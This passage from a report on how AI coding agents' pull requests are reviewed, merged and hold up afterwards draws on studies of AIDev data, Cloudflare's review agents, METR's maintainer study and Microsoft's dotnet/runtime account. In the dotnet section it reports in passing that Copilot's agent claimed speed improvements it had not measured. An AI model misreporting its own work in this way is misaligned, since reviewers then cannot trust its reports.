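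According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), work with a single reviewer most often added a feature, while pull requests involving several people were most often fixes. New features therefore tended to get fewer reviewers, but the study did not track the code after the merge to see whether this caused harm.

A person who both requests and approves a change can miss a mistake in the request. A developer who forgot the American customers when writing the date issue will probably not think of them when reading the diff. The code matches the issue and the tests pass, but a colleague who handles American accounts might notice the problem immediately.

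GitHub's ban on approving one's own Copilot task has no effect in a project that doesn't require approvals. A solo maintainer also has no colleague to ask for a review. For them, a remote agent removes the chance to correct the work as it happens and doesn't add a second reviewer.

### Pointers to existing code

Reviewers' comments give some idea of what they find. Farrag cites a study by Haider and Zimmermann, who sorted inline comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes. The most frequent was whether the code worked correctly, followed by restructuring, documentation and style. Older research on human code, also cited by Farrag, found that most defects caught in review made the code harder to understand or change without affecting what it visibly did.

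Farrag's own study looks at code that already exists elsewhere in the project, which is hard to see in a diff. In one example, an agent edited a file in a note-taking app, and the reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was in a file the agent had not touched. The agent's code may have worked, so a test would not necessarily have exposed the missed chance to reuse the function.

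To measure how common this is, Farrag collected 92,042 comments that people left on agents' pull requests in 2,034 projects between December 2024 and September 2026. A program picked out the names of files, functions and other items in each comment and looked them up in the project as it stood before the change. It counted the comment if a name matched something outside the files the pull request changed.

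The program found such a reference in 6.5% of comments. Of these, 58% named a function, class or other defined item, and 33% named a file or folder. To check for coincidence, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, where they matched in 1.1% of comments.

References to outside code were more common in larger projects. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files multiplied the odds that a comment contained one by 1.35 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). If 5% of comments contained such a reference in a project with 100 files, the model would predict about 6.6% in one with 1,000. Larger projects also produce more accidental matches, but the rise remained after Farrag subtracted them. Most of the rise seems to occur between small and mid-sized projects. Above 1,500 files, the estimate showed no further rise but was too imprecise to rule one out.

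Farrag had expected the rise to be steeper for agents, reasoning that an agent sees only a limited part of a large project and so misses more of it. The evidence for this is weak. In the 1,845 projects with comments on both kinds of work, the odds rose by a factor of 1.40 for agents and 1.41 for people. In a model that adjusted for differences between projects, the rise was steeper for agents by a factor of 1.15. Farrag had decided in advance that anything below 1.25 was too small to matter, and this result narrowly met that criterion. The difference disappeared when the model also accounted for the month and the agent. There was also no clear difference when comparing work within the same project and month.

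A simpler explanation is that a larger project contains more helpers and conventions for reviewers to mention, whoever wrote the change. The comparison also doesn't fully separate agents' work from humans' work. Just over half of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that a developer had opened under their own account, and that developer may have added what the agent missed. Some of the "human" pull requests may contain unmarked AI code.

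In a validation sample, about 80% of the references the program flagged were genuine, but it found only 59% of the genuine references on agents' pull requests and 39% of those on humans' pull requests, so the 6.5% is probably too low. After a correction for these errors, the link with project size was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Farrag finalized the analysis plan only after seeing results from an earlier round.

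In about three-quarters of the genuine references, the reviewer told the author to use, follow, update or look at the item, according to labels that came mostly from language models. Project members were no more likely than outsiders to make such references, so naming existing code may not require inside knowledge. An agent could perhaps have found some of that code with a better search. Instruction files made no clear difference to the link with project size, though the estimate was again imprecise.

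### How a review agent works

Many teams now have a review agent read a change before a person does. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first tried several existing AI review tools, but found them too inflexible for an organisation of its size. It then gave a model the diff and asked it to find bugs. The result was a flood of vague suggestions, including advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system it built instead, which divides the work among several agents:

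1. When an engineer opens a merge request, which is GitLab's name for a pull request, a coordinating agent starts as part of CI.
2. The coordinator launches up to seven specialist reviewers, each with its own instructions. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, release management and the company's engineering rules.
3. Each specialist can read other files and search the codebase, and returns its findings in a fixed format.
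4. The coordinator removes duplicates, judges how serious each problem is and posts a single comment. It can approve clean code and block a merge over a serious fault.

The specialists can search beyond the diff, so they could in principle find an existing helper that an author missed. The coordinator keeps the seven sets of remarks from overwhelming the engineer.

Cloudflare's AI code review system ran 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in its first 30 days, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). A typical review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98. Before the system was introduced, engineers on Cloudflare's internal projects often waited hours for a first review. The agents reported about 1.2 problems per review, a number Cloudflare deliberately kept low, and engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of merge requests. The low override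 rate could mean that engineers agreed with the system's decisions or that the system rarely blocked anything. Neither figure measures how many of the reported problems were real or how many problems the agents missed.

### Reviews by agents alone

On public GitHub, agent-written pull requests with comments only from review agents fare worse than those with comments only from people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 agent-written pull requests with inline review comments. Reviewers requested changes on 16% of them. The comparison uses only the 2,456 on which reviewers commented without formally approving or requesting changes, because review agents working alone never did either.

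| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| More people than agents | 278 | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| More agents than people | 117 | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Only agents | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |

Excluding pull requests that were still open, 76% of those with only human comments were merged, compared with 56% of those with only agents' comments. The agents' comments may explain little of this difference. People are more likely to comment on a change they want, and a pull request with no human comments may have interested nobody.

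Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that useless comments were part of the cause. They took the 98 pull requests that had only agents' comments and closed without merging, and calculated a "signal ratio" for each:

signal ratio = comments about critical or important problems ÷ all comments

Critical problems included crashes, security holes and changes that break other programs. Important ones concerned architecture, performance and maintainability. The researchers searched for keywords associated with each kind, then checked the matches by hand. The signal ratio was 30% or less on 60% of the 98 pull requests, and 12 of the 13 review agents had an average ratio below 60%.

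These results don't show that noisy reviews cause rejection, because the researchers did not calculate the ratio for merged pull requests, where the agents may have been just as noisy. The keywords can also miss useful comments. A warning that "American invoices will now have the wrong month" might contain none of them and count as noise, even though it would be the most valuable comment on the date fix. GitHub's security scanner was the most frequent reviewer in the group, present on 36 of the 98 pull requests. As Li and colleagues point out, it applies fixed rules and is not an AI agent.

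A better test of a comment's value is whether the pull request's author acts on it, although authors may ignore correct comments or follow bad ones. A study cited by Chowdhury and colleagues found that authors addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent. Sun and colleagues, cited by Farrag, found that comments were more likely to lead to changes when they were short, contained code and came from a manually started review.

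### When author and reviewer share a provider

The company that makes a coding agent often also makes the tool that reviews its pull requests. Li and colleagues found that GitHub's review agent produced 91% of the automated reviews of Copilot's pull requests, and Cursor's review agent produced 54% of the automated reviews of Cursor's. This is convenient because both tools come in one product and the first review arrives quickly.

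Li and colleagues worry that such a reviewer may overlook style problems or hidden errors that fall outside the assumptions it was tuned to. The two agents may also share a mistake. If both run on the same model and the coding agent reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April, the reviewer may read it the same way and miss the error. The study did not measure whether same-provider reviewers miss more, and using a reviewer from another provider would not necessarily help, because models from different providers can make the same guess. Giving the reviewer different information, such as a list of the customers' countries, might help more than changing its provider.

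Some review agents write fixes themselves, including on work by other companies' agents. Each fix is new AI-written code that somebody has to check. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* examined 519 pull requests in which the review agent CodeRabbit proposed a fix, and found that 81 followed work credited to another company's agent. Developers merged 57 of the 81.

### Tests in agents' pull requests

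Tests check the same behaviour every time, even though a reviewer may be tired or in a hurry. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,500 agent pull requests from popular projects. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

| Agent | Touched a test file, July 2025 | Changed those tests again after submission | Median lines changed, without tests | Median lines changed, with tests |
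|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 58% | 4% | 39 | 133 |
| Claude Code | 55% | 34% | 183 | 1,736 |
| GitHub Copilot | 44% | 45% | 49 | 323 |
| Devin | 34% | 59% | 78 | 335 |
| Cursor | 23% | 39% | 139 | 852 |

The second column of figures covers all the pull requests with tests, not only July's. Haque and colleagues read later changes to a test file as a sign that the first version was inadequate. That may sometimes be true, but tests also change when a reviewer asks for different behaviour, and the data do not show whether a person or an agent made the edit. Codex's figure is low partly because its pull requests merged so fast.

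Pull requests with tests were several times larger than those without. They also took longer to close for every agent except Codex. Copilot's median was 24 hours with tests and 5.5 hours without. Larger changes take longer, so the tests may not have caused the delay. For most agents, pull requests with tests were merged about as often as those without.

The study did not assess the quality of the tests. Vaughan separately reports that when agents changed both code and tests, coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) rose in only 36% of Java pull requests and 23% of Python ones. But coverage is an imperfect measure of quality. A test with an American invoice dated 03/04/2026 would catch the date bug, but it might run the same lines as the existing tests and leave coverage unchanged. A test that expects the wrong date could raise coverage, even though it would pass with the bug and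 fail once someone fixed it.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often write a test for one particular solution, so the test may reject another that works equally well.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

A change can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that uses tests to judge whether a solution is correct. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

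To gauge how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore expressed the AI results as a percentage of that baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. By this measure, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

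The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection:

- the code was verbose, badly styled or did not follow the project's standards;
- the patch broke something elsewhere in the project;
- the patch did not properly fix the issue, even though it had passed the tests.

Better tests could catch the last two kinds of fault. Following a project's conventions is harder to test, although automatic style checks cover part of it. In a small check of patches that had failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted a solution on only 1 of 27 issues, so the tests seldom rejected good work in these three projects.

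The results do not show that agents cannot meet the standard, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human authors had usually revised their patches after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without CI and ignored missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark itself as "Flawed".

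The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had previously merged. They rated around 85% of those patches as at least four-fifths of the way to a mergeable change, so the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches. A remote agent's pull request can therefore pass with one reviewer and fail with another, even when the code and tests are the same.

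## How often is remote agents' work accepted?

In 2025, GitHub projects merged between 38% and 91% of an agent's pull requests, depending on the agent and which pull requests researchers counted. Merge rates are easy to calculate because GitHub records when somebody merges or closes a pull request. But they also reflect which tasks people give an agent, which projects they use it on and whether they throw away bad attempts before opening a pull request.

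### The AIDev dataset

Many of the studies use AIDev, a public dataset from Queen's University in Canada. It covers 932,791 pull requests by five products (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories. The data ends on 1 August 2025, so its merge rates are for agents that are now more than a year old.

Researchers mostly use a smaller, curated set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. The dataset adds reviews, comments, commits, linked issues and a task label that a language model assigned to each of these pull requests. Codex produced 21,799 of the pull requests and Claude Code only 459, so an average over this set mostly describes Codex.

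Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, followed AIDev's method to collect later pull requests. They looked for these marks:

- a branch name that begins with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/";
- Devin's own bot account as the author;
- a line in the description that credits Claude as co-author.

These marks don't show whether anyone watched the agent. Copilot's and Devin's marks are fairly good signs of remote work, because those agents open pull requests from their own accounts. But a developer who steers Claude Code in a terminal and then asks it to open a pull request can leave the same mark as an unattended run. Some of Cursor's pull requests may also come from sessions that a developer followed closely. Because AIDev identifies agents' work by these marks, it includes both remote work and work that a developer supervised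 as it happened.

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025, which they found by searching for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". They describe the agent as autonomous, but their example is a developer giving it instructions at the command line. Many of the 567 were probably closer to attended work than to a task someone assigned and left.

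Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests, compared with 91.0% of 567 pull requests that the same developers had made in the same projects without the agent. This comparison is fairer than most because the developers and maintainers were the same, but the tasks still differed. For example, 18.8% of a sample of the merged agent pull requests involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones.

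### Merge rates by agent

The three studies in the table count pull requests differently. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) uses the curated AIDev set and reports merged pull requests as a share of all those submitted, including those still open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, 7,156 in total. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied closed pull requests in popular Python projects up to November 2025.

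| Agent | Rahman and colleagues, average of task types | Pinna and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, raw | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 78% | 91% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 66% | 72% | 79% | 84% |
| Cursor | 67% | 75% | 55% | 64% |
| GitHub Copilot | 45% | 68% | 70% | 60% |
| Devin | 55% | 62% | 38% | 43% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that estimates each agent's acceptance rate in a typical project. Codex's rate falls from 91% to 74%, probably because many of its pull requests came from a few projects that merge nearly everything. Claude Code now ranks first, but its lead over Codex is small enough to be due to chance.

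Copilot's reported merge rate ranges from 45% to 70%, partly because Rahman and colleagues count open pull requests as unmerged. Merge rates also depend on when an agent opens a pull request. Copilot's agent starts by opening a draft, so an abandoned attempt can later count as a rejection. Codex users can inspect the result first and discard it without leaving a public trace. Codex would then have a higher merge rate even if both agents wrote equally good code.

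Acceptance rates changed little over time for most agents. Pinna and colleagues found a steady upward trend only for Devin, from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, though its rate varied widely from week to week. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the period in which each project used agents into four equal parts and found no clear difference in acceptance between them. Those projects merged about 85% of people's pull requests throughout.

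Amplifying's page on GitHub Copilot is the best source for 2026. Between 10 August and 4 October, projects merged 78,769 of 115,560 pull requests by Copilot's agent, or 68.2%. The count stops about ten days before the page's update to give recent pull requests time to merge. Amplifying doesn't specify whether the total includes pull requests that are still open.

Amplifying's figure is almost the same as the 68.0% that Pinna and colleagues found for mid-2025, but this doesn't show that the agent failed to improve. Pinna and colleagues studied popular projects and required an outside comment, whereas Amplifying's figure covers public GitHub more broadly. People may also have given the agent harder tasks by 2026.

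A list from Amplifying puts merge rates at 91.5% for Claude Code, 87.1% for Codex, 80.5% for Copilot, 66.4% for Cursor and 61.3% for Devin. Copilot's rate is 12 points above the autumn figure, but the difference can't be read as a trend because the list is undated. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate combined with little review means that the work was merged automatically, without a person's approval.

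### Merge rates by task

Projects accept some kinds of work much more readily than others. In this table, the first column of figures comes from Pinna and colleagues and the other two from Rahman and colleagues.

| Task | All five agents | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | 84% | 84% | 44% |
| Documentation | 82% | 92% | 61% |
| CI configuration | 75% | 86% | 63% |
| Build configuration | 73% | 87% | 50% |
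| Restructuring code | 71% | 80% | 48% |
| New features | 66% | 81% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 66% | 82% | 42% |
| Tests | 62% | 84% | 37% |
| Performance | 55% | 68% | 27% |

Agents may be better at writing documentation than at speeding up code, but reviewers may also be less strict about documentation because mistakes in it usually do less harm.

Because of these differences, two teams can get different merge rates from the same agent. Pinna and colleagues' exact rates are 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for new features. Suppose one team assigns 80% documentation and 20% features, and another does the reverse:

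- mostly documentation: 0.8 × 82.1 + 0.2 × 66.1 = 78.9%;
- mostly features: 0.2 × 82.1 + 0.8 × 66.1 = 69.3%.

The first team's rate is almost ten percentage points higher, although the agent performs equally well for both teams on each kind of task. A team's rate can also rise from one quarter to the next because the team has stopped assigning features to the agent.

But task mix doesn't explain every gap. In Rahman and colleagues' data, projects merged about 83% of Codex pull requests and 43% of Copilot ones. If Copilot had received Codex's mix of tasks but kept its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still have been about 43%. Something else must explain the gap, such as differences in the projects, the pull requests that were still open, or the agents themselves. The task labels are also broad. "Bug fix" covers both correcting a typo in an error message and finding a fault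 that appears once a month.

Pinna and colleagues found the widest gap between agents on testing tasks, where 77.8% of Cursor's pull requests and 33.3% of Claude Code's were merged, but both figures come from few pull requests. The evidence of a real difference is strongest for bug fixes, where the merge rates were 83.0% for Codex, 80.4% for Cursor and 45.6% for Devin. The researchers compared pairs of agents within each type of task. Only 6 of the 64 comparisons showed a difference too large to attribute to chance, and five of those were for bug fixes. Even these results are tentative, because the statistical tests did not account for some projects being stricter than others.

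### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers often close a pull request without giving a reason. Watanabe and colleagues read all 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests in their study and found no explanation for 59 of them. The table shows the most common reasons for the rest.

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| The team chose another solution | 11 |
| The developer only wanted to run the automatic checks | 5 |
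| The change was too large to review | 3 |
| The project had moved on | 3 |
| Poor design | 2 |
| The author or project had become inactive | 2 |

Only four of the 92 had a recorded technical fault: two were poorly designed, one was needlessly complicated and one broke the user interface. Another developer withdrew a pull request because they could not be sure Claude's output was right. The true number of faulty changes may be much higher, since a maintainer who sees bad code can close the pull request without explaining why. The categories also depend partly on judgement, and the two researchers who assigned them initially agreed on 68.5% of cases.

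Large pull requests may be a particular risk with agents. Watanabe and colleagues found that about 40% of a sample of merged agent pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of human ones. They recommend giving an agent small tasks that each fit in one pull request.

Some reasons for rejection may be specific to agents. *Why Agentic PRs Get Rejected* (2026) summarises a study in which Nakashima and colleagues examined 654 rejected pull requests and found seven reasons that appeared only in agents' work.

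Rejection can be a poor measure of the code in a pull request. In one case from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, a developer spent about five weeks on a pull request that Codex had started, and wrote along the way that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot". The developer finally closed it because part of the login handling was still missing. It was recorded as a rejection, although some of the work was apparently usable.

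### Copilot's agent in dotnet/runtime

The most detailed public account of a single project comes from Microsoft. It covers the dotnet/runtime repository, which contains the core of .NET, the company's platform for building software. The repository has about 14 million lines of text, and its code runs on Windows, Linux, macOS, phones and web browsers. The team began using Copilot's cloud agent on 19 May 2025, the day it launched, and the account covers the period up to 22 March 2026. Its author, Stephen Toub, works on .NET and was one of the agent's two heaviest users.

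Microsoft owns GitHub, so it has an interest in the agent's success, but the repository is public and outsiders can check the pull requests. A maintainer requested every one of the agent's pull requests.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Closed | Still open | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% |
| Outside contributors | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% |
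| Copilot's agent | 878 | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% |
| Other bots | 810 | 666 | 109 | 35 | 85.9% |

Toub warns against reading the gap in merge rate between the agent and the staff as a difference in skill. Staff kept much of the complex work for themselves and gave the agent more limited tasks, which should have raised its rate. But they also used it for experiments that a person might have abandoned before opening a pull request, which lowered the rate. In 59 cases the agent changed no lines, because someone had dropped the task early or the problem no longer existed. Without those cases, its merge rate would have been 73.1%.

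The agent's results were similar in six other repositories that the .NET team maintains, where merge rates ranged from 64.8% to 79.7%.

#### Setup and instructions

At first the agent could not build the project because the repository had no agent instruction file and the firewall blocked packages the build needed. So the agent proposed code it had not compiled or tested. Because the repository is public, people on Hacker News and Reddit saw the results and mocked them. One pull request attracted more than a hundred comments, many hostile, before the team locked the discussion.

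The team then allowed access to the package servers, explained how to build the code and added setup steps. The merge rate for pull requests rose from 38.1% before the first of these changes to 69% afterward.

Later instructions covered habits that experienced colleagues took for granted. For example, a test shouldn't check the exact wording of an error message, because it may appear in another language on a different computer. After the team added such guidelines, reviewers deleted or rewrote fewer of the agent's tests.

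Toub concludes that preparation matters more than the model. An agent that can't compile its code is clearly at a disadvantage, but the figures don't isolate the effect of the instructions. The agent opened only 24 pull requests in May 2025, so the earlier group is very small. The team also learned which tasks to assign, and newer models replaced older ones.

The monthly merge rates suggest that several of these factors mattered. The rate rose from 41.7% in May to about 69% in June and July, when there were few pull requests. It fell to about 60% from August to October, and has stayed between 69% and 72% since November. The average for the first three months of 2026 was about 71%, although many of the March pull requests were still open.

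#### Results by task and size

| Task | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing old code | 77 | 84.7% |
| Tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Restructuring code | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

Performance changes were accepted least often, as in the AIDev studies. Toub says the agent could write complicated optimisations if someone told it exactly what to do, but it reported speed improvements it had not measured. The team now requires a benchmark result for every performance change and has set up the agent to request one from a separate testing bot.

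Tests did better here than in the AIDev data, where their merge rate was below average. Reviewers still had to remove redundant tests. Toub was more concerned about tests that treated an existing bug as correct behaviour.

| Lines changed | Merge rate | Pull requests merged or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 80% | 160 |
| 11 to 50 | 77% | 195 |
| 51 to 100 | 75% | 104 |
| 101 to 500 | 64% | 197 |
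| 501 to 1,000 | 68% | 44 |
| More than 1,000 | 72% | 32 |

Small changes succeeded most often. The success rate appeared to rise again for the largest changes, but that group included only 32 pull requests, so the rise could be chance. Toub attributes it to the largest changes often being mechanical and well defined. In one example, the agent removed obsolete build conditions from 112 files, following a strategy that Toub had typed on his phone. It searched only part of the repository at first, and he had to tell it to search the rest.

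#### A change the agent could not test

The agent's machine ran Linux, but much of .NET has separate code for Windows. In October 2025, Toub asked the agent to make an internal function use BCrypt, a cryptography library built into Windows. The agent could write the code but could not run it on Windows.

The agent's first version mixed the code for different systems together, and the agent split it into separate files only after several rounds of feedback. The change also made some finished programs larger, which someone had to investigate. The team closed the pull request after more than 20 commits.

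Toub blames both the lack of a Windows machine and the agent's weak grasp of design. The missing machine made every correction slower, because when a test failed on Windows, a person had to pass the result back to the agent before it could try again. The team now usually uses an AI agent on a developer's own machine for this kind of code.

#### Review load

In January 2026, Toub opened nine pull requests from his phone during a flight. He estimates that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of assigning tasks created five to nine hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three were still open despite his reminders. The team eventually merged seven and closed two.

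The agent's merged pull requests also took more discussion than people's, with a median of 10 comments compared with 7. Toub and one colleague wrote 36% of the human comments on the agent's work, and Toub acknowledges that the arrangement would suffer if the main reviewers burned out. But the number of people taking part grew from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026.

People added commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, whereas only 10% of merged human pull requests contained commits by someone other than the author. The agent's pull requests were merged 86.2% of the time when a person had added commits, compared with 55.1% when nobody had. The added commits may have made some pull requests acceptable, but people presumably also spent their time on those that already looked promising.

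#### Why the team closed 253 pull requests

Toub had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the closed pull requests by reason.

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Abandoned draft | 112 |
| Wrong approach | 41 |
| Another pull request replaced it | 32 |
| The team rejected the design | 20 |
| Useful exploration | 20 |
| Too complex for the agent | 10 |
| CI or infrastructure problem | 7 |
| Somebody had already fixed the problem | 6 |
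| Duplicate | 5 |

The repository automatically closes drafts after 30 days without activity. Toub treats the 112 drafts closed this way as a failure by the team, which asked for the work and then didn't review it. That may be too generous to the agent, because people may have glanced at some of the drafts and decided they weren't worth the effort. He also proposes counting useful explorations, design discussions and already-fixed problems as successes, which would raise the rate from 67.9% to 73.7%. A model did the classification, which involves a good deal of judgement, so the plain merge rate is easier to compare with other projects.

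### What a merge or a rejection proves

A merge shows that someone with the necessary permission, or an automatic rule, accepted the change, but not that the change was correct or complete. In dotnet/runtime, the agent fixed a bug in the decoding of Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The program gave a false out-of-space error when the text contained blanks. The agent added the missing check and some tests, and the team merged them. The fix was correct but covered only the reported case, and the developer who had reported the bug later found other variations of it and had to reopen the issue. The mistaken first fix for the date bug would also count as a success if a reviewer overlooked the American invoices.

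A merge also doesn't prove that anyone looked carefully, since Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests. They also used a classifier to check whether commit messages explained what had changed and why. Codex had the highest merge rate but the lowest share of good messages, averaging 32% across task types, so clear commit messages don't explain why projects accepted its work so often.

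A merged change may also have required a lot of human work. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests received further commits after the first, most often to fix bugs. Claude helped with some of these revisions. But the researchers couldn't count corrections developers made before opening the pull request, and someone working beside the agent in a terminal may have made many.

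A rejected pull request can still save time. Toub asked the agent to make .NET refuse certain unusual search patterns that it accepts. The agent found the right place in the code and made the change neatly, but it had to alter existing tests to make them pass. Reading those tests, Toub realised that earlier developers had allowed the patterns on purpose. He closed both the pull request and the issue, and estimates that finding this out himself would have taken several hours.

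## How does the code hold up after it is merged?

Suppose a reviewer merges the mistaken first fix for the date bug, and American invoices start to show the wrong month. The team might undo the whole change, rewrite the function, add a correction in another file, or not notice the problem for a year. Each outcome leaves a different trace in the repository, so researchers use several measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
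|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Merged changes that a later commit undoes | Repairs that keep part of the change, and reverts that the commit message doesn't mention |
| Churn | Later rewriting of added code | The reason for the rewriting, which may be a new feature rather than a fault |
| Survival | Added lines that nobody has changed after a given time | Faults that nobody has found, and code that nobody uses |
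| Security warnings | Patterns that a scanner associates with flaws | Flaws that depend on context; some warnings are also false alarms |
| Later bug fixes | Fixes that researchers trace back to the change | Unreported bugs, and fixes made elsewhere in the code |

### Kraishan's comparison of five agents

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared the 33,596 agent pull requests in the curated AIDev set with 4,027 human ones. The 37,623 pull requests come from 2,807 repositories and date from December 2024 to July 2025.

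For each merged pull request, a program found the file that the pull request had changed most and looked up every commit to that file in the next 90 days. If any commit message described a revert, the pull request counted as reverted.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Odds compared with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
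| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| People | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

Only Codex and Devin clearly differed from people. As in other studies of AIDev, Codex has a large effect on the average. The five agents' combined rate is about 7.7%, but 13% without Codex.

These rates are probably too high for both agents and people. If a colleague reverts an unrelated logging change in the file that holds the date parser, the date fix counts as reverted too. The comparison between agents and people is also imprecise, because the human pull requests came from 810 repositories and only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those same repositories. Codex's low rate may therefore partly reflect projects that have no human pull requests in the sample.

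#### Security and structure

Kraishan also scanned the code that 8,933 of the pull requests added in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for "security smells", such as a password written directly into the code. The scan found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Cursor had the lowest rate (1.6%) and Claude Code the highest (9.5%). Claude Code's pull requests were much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 to 96 for the other groups, so each had more code in which a smell could be found. Per line, all five agents had rates close to the human rate.

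This kind of pattern matching is fragile. An early version of one pattern wrongly flagged ordinary import lines as flaws, which inflated that category's count about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

Claude Code also wrote the most deeply nested code, with a median of four levels of conditions and loops inside one another, compared with three for the other agents and for people. Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor usually added comments to their code, while the typical change from Codex, Devin or a person had none.

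#### Churn and review

Kraishan measured churn by dividing the number of later commits to the main file by the size of the pull request. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. Size explains at least some of this gap, because five later commits give a score of 10 for a 50-line change but 1 for a 500-line change. Copilot's files had the fewest later commits when the count was not divided by size.

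Copilot's pull requests received the most scrutiny, with an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes. Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. But review records existed for only 5% of Codex's pull requests, 51% of Copilot's, and none of those written by humans. The data therefore can't show whether closer review led to fewer reverts.

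### How long added code lasts

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, tracked how long functions and classes written by agents and by people lasted. Of the agents' 7,338 functions and classes, 7.3% were later removed, compared with 4.1% of the people's 8,089. Among those removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for the agents' code and 34 days for the people's.

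Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents' symbols disappear sooner because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change often. Differences between projects could also explain the result, since the study does not match agents and people within the same repositories. The study also counts a symbol as removed if any later commit deletes it, so some removals could be tidying up before the merge.

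Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, compared agents only with people in the same project and found no sign that agents' code was short-lived. They tracked every source line that about 2,800 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories, until somebody changed it or 2025 ended. By the end of 2025, 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's had changed.

Among lines of code that had not yet been changed, those written by Codex were 31% less likely to change at any given moment than human-written lines in the same project, and those written by Copilot were 25% less likely. Devin's lines changed about as quickly as human-written ones. Cursor and Claude Code had too few pull requests to judge.

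The percentages give every pull request equal weight. When the researchers counted every line equally instead, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant. They illustrate the effect of weighting with an invented project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code changed is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does.

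In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the data in 88 ways to test how much such choices affect the result. For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as a group, the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. The result for Devin was much less stable. In comparisons across projects, its code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses when every line was treated as independent, but in only 3 after allowing for lines in the same project tending to change together. No comparison within projects found a difference.

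### Later bugs and vulnerabilities

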